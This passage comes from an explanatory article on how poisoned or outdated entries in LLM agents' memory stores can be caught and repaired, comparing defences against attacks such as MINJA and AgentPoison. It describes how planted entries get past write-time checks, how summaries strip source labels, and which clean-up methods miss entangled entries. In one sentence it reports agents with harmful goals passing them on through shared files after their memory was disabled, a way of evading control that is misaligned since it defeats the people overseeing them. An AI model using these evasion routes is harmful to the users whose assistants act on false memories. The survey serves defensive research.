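So more than 98% of the accusations would be wrong. Even if the test caught every planted entry, only about 2% of its accusations would be correct. Flagging fewer honest errors would help much more. For half of its accusations to be correct while it catches 90% of planted entries, the test could flag only about 0.09% of honest errors, or roughly 1 in 1,100.

Combining several kinds of evidence is more realistic than finding a single test that good. The test above is 18 times as likely to flag a planted entry as an honest error (90% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds that an entry was planted from 1:999 to 18:999. If the investigator also finds a clue that is 20 times as likely to appear with a planted entry as with an honest error, such as hidden text in the source, the odds rise to 360:999, or about a 26% chance. A third clue as strong as the second raises the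 chance to about 88%.

These figures assume the clues are independent, but some aren't. For example, an entry with many near-copies will also tend to show an unusual retrieval pattern, so counting the two as separate clues would overstate the strength of the evidence.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is also invented, and there is no good estimate of the real rate, which presumably differs between kinds of error. An investigator rarely picks a false entry at random, and an entry that redirected a payment is more likely to have been planted than one that gets a meeting time wrong. If 1 in 20 false entries that redirected payments were planted, a flag from the same test would be right about 49% of the time.

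## Defences and repair, and which problem each one addresses

A defence usually checks one property of a memory entry, such as where it came from, how useful it looks or whether other entries agree with it. Each property is only a proxy for whether the entry is true, so a check that stops most planted entries may do nothing about unintentional errors, and some checks against attackers can make drift worse.

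### When the agent writes an entry

The simplest defence is a narrower rule about what the agent may save. Torres and colleagues built one called AM-Sentry, in which a language model judges each candidate entry before it reaches the store. It has three levels of strictness. The loosest asks only whether the information is likely to be useful. The middle level scores the entry from 0 to 1 on how identifiable its source is (o), how reliable it seems (r), how risky its type is (t) and how useful it is (u). It then computes

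usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The system stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has t = 1 and an untrusted email has o = 0.2, so an instruction in such an email has a vulnerability of 0.8 and the system rejects it. A colleague's new email address counts as contact information, with t = 0.1, so in the same email its vulnerability is only 0.08. Only the usefulness score can then stop a false address, which can look as useful as a real one.

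At the strictest level, a model checks the entry against a seven-point list, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether anyone can verify it and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the incoming text manipulated the first.

Checking entries for usefulness did little to keep out planted ones. A-MAC, an earlier system that considers only usefulness, admitted 84% of them on average. The middle level of AM-Sentry still admitted at least 70% with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level admitted an average of 15% across those two models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the checklist. When Torres and colleagues also screened entries at retrieval, the attack's overall success rate fell below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama.

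The loss in usefulness was small. With A-MEM as the memory system, one measure of answer quality fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights by intuition.

Quality checks can also reduce accidental error, as strict selection did for EHRAgent. But in a working system, these checks usually have to rely on plausibility or apparent success, and an attacker can create memories that have both, as in MemoryGraft.

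A contradiction check can preserve an outdated fact because it gives a lower rating to the accurate entry that would replace it. This may not happen often, since AM-Sentry's utility tests included changed deadlines and contact details, and the utility scores barely fell.

A system can also ask the user to approve new memories. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory operations in which a proposed entry stays invisible to the agent until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer sees what the entry would change in the existing memory. This could stop both planted and accidental errors, but only if the reviewer knows the right answer. An employee who doesn't know who handles bookings will probably approve an entry that names Northline.

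People who review dozens of entries a day may also stop reading them closely. *memorywire* can optionally approve entries automatically once the reviewer has made the same decision often enough, which saves effort but removes the check from familiar-looking entries. Munirathinam tested whether pending entries stay hidden, which doesn't show whether reviewers catch false ones.

### Source labels, and how summaries lose them

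Many later defences depend on provenance labels, although the labels themselves don't keep an entry out of memory. *memorywire* has a field for each entry's source. *SuperLocalMemory* records which agent wrote the entry, through which channel, how trusted that agent was at the time, and every later change.

An entry labelled with a trustworthy source can still be wrong, for example if an employee who mistakenly believes Northline is still the provider tells the assistant so.

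Summarising can also remove the source label. When a model condenses an outside email and many of the user's remarks into one sentence, that sentence has no single source. A simple system then records the agent as the sentence's author, so the outside claim looks internal, as in the scenario Ahad and colleagues describe.

A claim can also gain authority when trusted tools repeat it or when attackers arrange for several sources to confirm it. Lin and colleagues describe a design, TMA-NM, that considers both cases. TMA-NM ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin and to explicit endorsement, so repetition alone adds none. The design still relies on the system to label the origin correctly.

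One fix is to give each summary the lowest trust level of anything the model read while writing it. But a long session often contains some outside text, so this could mark most summaries as untrusted. Dependencies on a source can spread widely. For example, LinEra, a deletion system that Lin and colleagues describe, records every source that the memory writer could see, and when someone deletes a source, everything derived from it becomes unreadable.

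In tests on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked on four turns at a time. (If a memory depends on four turns, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%.) The score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn windows. Writing memories from small pieces of text therefore keeps source labels much more precise, and in this test it also gave better answers.

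### In storage

Keeping the raw records protects against errors that come from rewriting. In the ARC-AGI experiments, raw records did better than every method of writing lessons. But they are too long to reread before every decision, so the method in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the records and the lessons.

They first examined 355 cases in which an agent failed with memory at a task it had solved in all three attempts without it. A language model judged that in 52% of these cases the agent had failed because it followed a memory entry. The most common problem was that the entry was wrong (20%). In other cases, the agent applied a valid entry outside its scope, misused it or overlooked a better one.

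The WikiTrace system links each lesson to the full record of the original task and a summary of why it succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open this evidence when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed task. The researchers tested the system on eight sets of tasks, including simulated household chores, science experiments and everyday apps.

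| Agent's memory | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from running the agent again without memory, so it measures how often the agent fails by chance at tasks it can usually do. Linked evidence reduced such failures more than lessons alone did. In the three simulated text worlds, the agent opened the evidence in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% of runs on hard ones.

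Reading the evidence may not explain the whole improvement. The agent given only the lessons also wasn't told to question them, and WikiTrace did better than lessons alone even in runs where the agent never opened a record.

These benchmarks measure unintentional errors and contain no planted entries. Linked evidence could reveal an attack if the original record shows something the lesson leaves out, such as an instruction in a stranger's email. It wouldn't help if the attacker had also supplied the record, because the lesson and its evidence would then agree. Opening the record could also expose the agent to the attacker's original text again.

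Expiry dates address facts that go out of date. In *memorywire*, an entry can have its own expiry date, and the system can delete, archive or down-rank entries that are old, uncertain or long unused. Expiry also limits how long a planted entry can influence the agent. But Lin and colleagues point out that a rule that spares frequently used entries may keep a planted entry and discard a legitimate one. Expiry dates are also imprecise, because a fact can become false before its entry expires or remain true afterwards.

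An empty expiry rule could delete an agent's whole memory. Munirathinam tested connections to five memory systems and found that in three of them, a rule with no conditions applied to every entry.

Giving each user a separate store blocks attacks that work through shared memory, such as MINJA. It also prevents mix-ups between users, such as an agent using another person's login. Lin and colleagues describe a study called MemLeak, which used simulated users and tested three ways to stop one user's entries from reaching another: separating the stores, filtering entries by owner, and checking the owner after retrieval. Each could block the leak. None would help a user whose own assistant reads a malicious email or writes a careless summary. Full separation also means users can't benefit from one another's experience.

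### Trust and agreement at retrieval

A memory system can rank entries from trusted sources higher. When Gao and colleagues did this, the share of corrupted answers fell by only about ten percentage points. Stronger penalties on untrusted sources can do more, but Lin and colleagues cite work in which such penalties also excluded legitimate evidence. An assistant needs a customer's email about a changed delivery date, for example, even though it comes from an untrusted source.

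*SuperLocalMemory* gives each agent that writes to memory a trust score:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α grows with good behaviour, such as consistent writing, and β grows with bad behaviour, such as contradictions or sudden bursts of entries. Every agent starts with a score of 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, and the system stops an agent from writing if its score falls below 0.3. In simulations of 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended near 0.95 and an agent that planted false entries throughout ended at 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began to plant false entries ended at 0.25, low enough for the system to block it. The final scores don't show how many false entries that agent could write before its score fell below 0.3.

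The score also applies to the agent rather than the text, so when an honest assistant summarises a malicious email, the attacker's claim gets the assistant's good score. An assistant that correctly reports a change of supplier can lose trust because its report contradicts older entries.

Another approach is to check whether memories agree with each other. A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence, retrieves several related memories and has a model work out what each one would lead the agent to do. If one leads to a different conclusion from the others, A-MemGuard treats it as suspicious. It also stores lessons about the attacks it detects.

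Later tests of A-MemGuard gave uneven results. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*. With GPT-5.4-mini, A-MemGuard cut MINJA's success rate from 90.71% to 14.44% on one set of hospital records, but only from 90.80% to 68.57% on general-knowledge questions. Torres and colleagues argue that A-MemGuard doesn't suit memories made up of plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

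Agreement is good evidence only if the entries are independent. Suppose the system retrieves five entries, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.9%. If all five come from the same announcement, which may be outdated, the chance is 10%, and the wrong entries all agree. An attacker who gets three planted entries into the five always wins the majority vote.

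Munirathinam tested agreement between whole memory stores. Two honest stores and one malicious store each returned a ranked list of entries, and the system gave an entry more credit the higher it ranked and the more lists it appeared in:

score = Σ 1/(60 + rank)

An entry near the top of both honest lists scores about 0.033, compared with 0.017 for an entry at the top of only the malicious list. With this rule, the system always returned the correct entries and none of the attacker's, even when the malicious store put 50 false entries at the top. When the system instead used the highest score that any store reported, 80% of the entries it returned were the attacker's.

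The test assumed that the honest stores always ranked the correct entries first, and the protection can fail once there are as many malicious stores as honest ones. The protection addresses stores that an attacker controls, not false entries that arrive through ordinary use. By default, *memorywire* writes each new entry to every store, so if an email contained a false claim, every store would hold the same false claim.

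According to Lin and colleagues, RobustRAG, a defence for document search, has a model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. For a particular query, it can mathematically guarantee a minimum quality of response as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit. For example, in a simple vote where five passages support the same answer, an attacker who corrupts two of them can reduce the majority to 3–2 but can't reverse it.

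This guarantee holds for both deliberate and accidental corruption, as long as the number of corrupted passages stays within the limit. It does not cover queries where most of the retrieved passages repeat the same error. Answering from each passage separately also makes tasks that need facts from several entries harder.

### Filtering retrieved entries

Agreement checks are slow because a model has to reason about each entry. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trained filter instead. Each time the agent retrieves an entry, a language model processes the user's original request and the task so far, including that entry. The filter takes the model's internal numerical representations of the request and the current step, compresses them to remove repetition and irrelevant detail, and classifies the entry as benign or poisoned. The idea is that a planted entry pulls the agent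 away from the user's request, which leaves a recognisable pattern.

The filter's training data came from AgentPoison attacks, and its tests used MINJA and AgentPoison with different triggers. On general-knowledge questions under AgentPoison, averaged over four models, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 46.72% to 19.57% at the retrieval stage and from 72.83% to 33.87% at the reasoning stage. Tasks took about 23 seconds with or without the filter, compared with 78 seconds with A-MemGuard.

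The end-to-end results are less impressive. Averaged over the published figures for the four models, the attack's final success rate fell from 55.9% to 31.3% with *MIND*, 31.6% with A-MemGuard, and 31.8% with a simple filter that rejects unusual-looking text. Perhaps many of the remaining wrong answers were unrelated to the attack. In the MINJA tests, *MIND* cut the rate of successful injections from 49.74% to 4.33%.

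*MIND* probably does little about drift. An outdated entry about Northline may lead the assistant to book a trip with the wrong company, but it doesn't pull the assistant away from the task of booking. A planted entry that makes the same claim might escape the filter for the same reason.

### Limiting what remembered text can authorise

The defences described so far try to determine whether an entry is safe to use. A system can also let the agent read a doubtful entry but limit what the agent can do based on it. MemLineage (Lin et al.) keeps signed records of each entry's source and the older entries it derives from, and a gate checks these records before the agent takes a sensitive action. For example, an entry derived from an untrusted web page might be used in an answer but couldn't by itself justify a payment.

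MemLineage's protection depends on correctly estimating which older entries influenced a new one. Its guarantee holds only if the important links score above a threshold. If one of them scores too low, MemLineage fails to connect the new entry to its untrusted source.

Provenance gates help mainly against poisoning, because an honest mistake from a trusted colleague passes them. Asking the user to confirm the exact value in an action can help against both poisoning and drift. Lin and colleagues describe PerMIT, a system that does this for values that come from the agent's surroundings and limits each confirmation to one tool. A user who has to confirm an account number may notice that it's wrong, whether an attacker planted it or the supplier has since changed banks.

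Another design, Proof-of-Execution Memory, deals with entries that record a safety check as already done. Before the agent skips the check, the system looks for a receipt from the trusted software that would have run it. This would protect against a false record, whether an attacker planted it or the agent made it by mistake.

These limits apply to actions, so they do little about an entry that works only through the assistant's advice.

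### Costs when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence mostly processes legitimate material. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured four defences without any attacks, running each one three times. The agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Mem0 as its memory. It read the first 150 turns of five long conversations and then answered 255 questions about them.

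| Defence | What it wrongly blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for known attack phrases | Nothing | 0% |
| Source check | Nothing | 0% |
| Language model checks each incoming turn | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Language model checks each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |
| All four together | Similar to the two model checks | 4.5% |

The source check blocks text that doesn't come from the user. Because the conversations had no source labels, the system treated every turn as the user's, so the check could never block anything. The fact that it had no measured downside is therefore almost no evidence of how it would behave on real email.

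The retrieval check withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A blind reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found good reason to drop only two. The check processed each memory alone, without the question or the conversation the memory came from, which may explain many of the mistakes.

Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any defence, but the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the check on incoming turns. Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts from later ones. Random variation was also large, with accuracy on one conversation moving by nine points under the source check even though the check had done nothing.

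False alarms might hurt an office assistant's performance more than these chat tests suggest, since real clients and suppliers often send instructions and changes of address that look like attacks. In a separate prompt-injection benchmark that Bhowmik cites, one detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success rate on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Deletion, rollback and wiping

Once someone has found a bad entry, deleting only that entry preserves as much useful information as possible. But the agent may already have derived other entries from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent repeatedly learned new skills from its use of old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills descended from them as well restored more, but not all of it. The same problem arises when the original entry was an accidental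 error rather than a planted one.

Rollback restores a saved copy of the whole memory. It removes the bad entry and everything derived from it without anyone having to identify those entries, but someone has to know when the problem began. It also discards everything the agent has learned since the copy was made. If an assistant stores 20 entries a day and an attacker planted one 60 days ago, restoring the copy from the day before the attack deletes about 1,200 entries. The system must also reapply any deletions that users have requested since that copy, or their private information will return.

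Rollback helps with drift only when the system itself introduced the error, such as through a bad round of summarising. It can't fix a fact that was true when the system made the copy but is now false, and it can even bring back an outdated fact that someone has since corrected.

Rolling memory back also doesn't undo what the agent has already done outside the memory store, such as making payments or sending emails. Lin and colleagues describe a more selective method, which traces the actions that depended on the faulty memory and recomputes only the affected steps. It took less computation and improved immediate recovery, but some errors came back.

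Wiping the memory removes planted and accidental errors alike, along with everything useful. The effect on performance depends on the memory. In the WikiTrace tests, an agent without memory scored about 11 points lower than one with lessons and evidence, but in the ARC-AGI tests, GPT-5.5 ended up ten points lower with its own lessons than without them. Wiping may also miss copies outside the store. In one study that Lin and colleagues cite, agents with harmful goals passed them on through shared files when the researchers disabled their memory.

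Munirathinam compared seven clean-up procedures on a companion benchmark, PurgeBench. It plants 30 entries of five kinds: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. An entangled entry hides an instruction inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. The benchmark scores recovery as

harmonic mean(share of planted entries removed, usefulness kept) × resistance to return

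The harmonic mean is zero if either part is zero. Doing nothing therefore scores zero, and so does wiping the store.

Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of planted entries but none of the entangled ones. If the five kinds were equally common, it removed 80% of the planted entries, which would allow a score of up to 0.89. The lower actual score means it also lost some useful information, or some of the planted material could return. A set of content detectors scored only 0.036 because they search for attack phrases and leaked secrets, while most of the planted entries read like plausible facts.

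The only automatic methods that worked on entangled entries also destroyed the useful memory. *memorywire*'s recovery tool instead hides suspicious entries that came from trusted sources until a person can review them.

Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the winning procedure, so the score needs independent confirmation. The result also depends on entries keeping their source labels. Deletion by source worked on the laundered entries, so their labels must still have marked them as untrusted, but a real summary might have lost those labels. The procedure also wouldn't remove an employee's honest mistake, because it comes from a trusted source.

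### Making suspicious entries fade

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes a repair called DREAM, which lowers the weight of suspicious entries instead of deleting them. The memory system multiplies each entry's similarity score by its weight, so it rarely retrieves entries with low weights. To find suspicious entries, DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding (the list of numbers used in similarity search) and measures how similar the result is to the original and to the average entry in memory. Each time an entry scores unusually low on a combination of these measures, DREAM treats it as more suspicious.

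In each round, a suspicious entry's weight is multiplied by e^(−λ), where

λ = λ₀ × (1 + k·s) × (1 − c)

Here, s measures how suspicious the entry is, c measures how useful and reliable it has been in past tasks, and λ₀ and k are settings. With λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10, which worked best on one set of hospital records, an entry with s = 0.3 and no record of usefulness keeps about 20% of its weight after one round and 4% after two.

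The table shows the attack's success rate, and accuracy on ordinary questions, without a defence and with DREAM.

| Attack and task | GPT-5.4-mini: attack success | Accuracy | Claude Haiku 4.5: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU hospital records | 100% → 2.14% | 70.83% → 85.03% | 62.50% → 3.74% | 45.83% → 75.00% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III hospital records | 100% → 0% | 54.55% → 62.34% | 37.50% → 0% | 37.50% → 57.14% |
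| AgentPoison, general knowledge | 60.00% → 0% | 26.20% → 61.20% | 80.00% → 3.48% | 28.00% → 46.96% |
| MINJA, eICU hospital records | 90.71% → 1.60% | 69.52% → 77.01% | 62.50% → 0% | 54.17% → 62.50% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III hospital records | 63.37% → 0% | 44.24% → 49.09% | 66.67% → 0% | 44.16% → 48.48% |
| MINJA, general knowledge | 90.80% → 12.00% | 28.50% → 58.40% | 45.60% → 2.80% | 21.60% → 62.40% |

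DREAM also used 37.7% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard and ran about twice as fast. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose in every case, perhaps because the planted entries had been interfering with those questions too.

However, the results depend on the settings. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 61.20% with the best settings but 32.4% when k was too high. The method also assumes that only a small share of the memory is malicious.

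DREAM doesn't check whether an entry is true. One of its three measures is called "semantic coherence", but it depends only on how similar the noisy embedding is to the original. A false claim about Northline and a true one about its replacement could respond similarly to noise. The tests also included no outdated facts or faulty summaries, so they give no direct evidence about drift.

The usefulness term could also cause trouble. If c is close to 1, λ is close to zero, so a false entry that the agent often uses without obvious failure could keep its weight. As the paper states the rule, an entry's weight recovers only if the entry has proved useful. With λ₀ = 0.4, an honest entry that no task has yet needed would lose about a third of its weight each round. This would help clear out stale notes, but a rarely needed warning could also lose most of its weight.

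### Defences against the two problems

Few of these studies tested both planted entries and honest errors, so many of the judgements below, especially those about drift, are inferences from how each method works.

| Defence or repair | Against poisoning | Against drift |
|---|---|---|
| Strict checks at writing | Good with a capable model, untested against attackers who adapt | Partial, and may reject true updates |
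| User approval | Only if the reviewer knows the truth | Only if the reviewer knows the truth |
| Source labels | Useful for later checks and clean-up | Little, since honest mistakes have good sources |
| Lessons linked to evidence | Untested, and fails if the evidence is false too | Good |
| Expiry dates | Limit how long an entry lasts | Good for outdated facts, but true ones expire too |
| Separate stores | Stop attacks through other users | Stop mix-ups between users |
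| Trust weighting | Modest | Little |
| Agreement (A-MemGuard) | Uneven, and fails against several planted entries | Isolated errors only |
| Certified limits (RobustRAG) | Good up to a set number of false passages | The same |
| Trained filter (*MIND*) | Partial | Probably little |
| Provenance gate (MemLineage) | Good for sensitive actions, weak for advice | Little |
| Confirming exact values | Good if the user knows the value | Good if the user knows the value |
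| Deletion by source | Good if labels survive, except for entangled entries | Little |
| Rollback | Good if the date is known | Undoes bad rewriting but can restore outdated facts |
| Wiping | Complete within the store | Complete within the store, but nothing useful survives |
| Fading (DREAM) | Good in tests of two attacks | Unknown |
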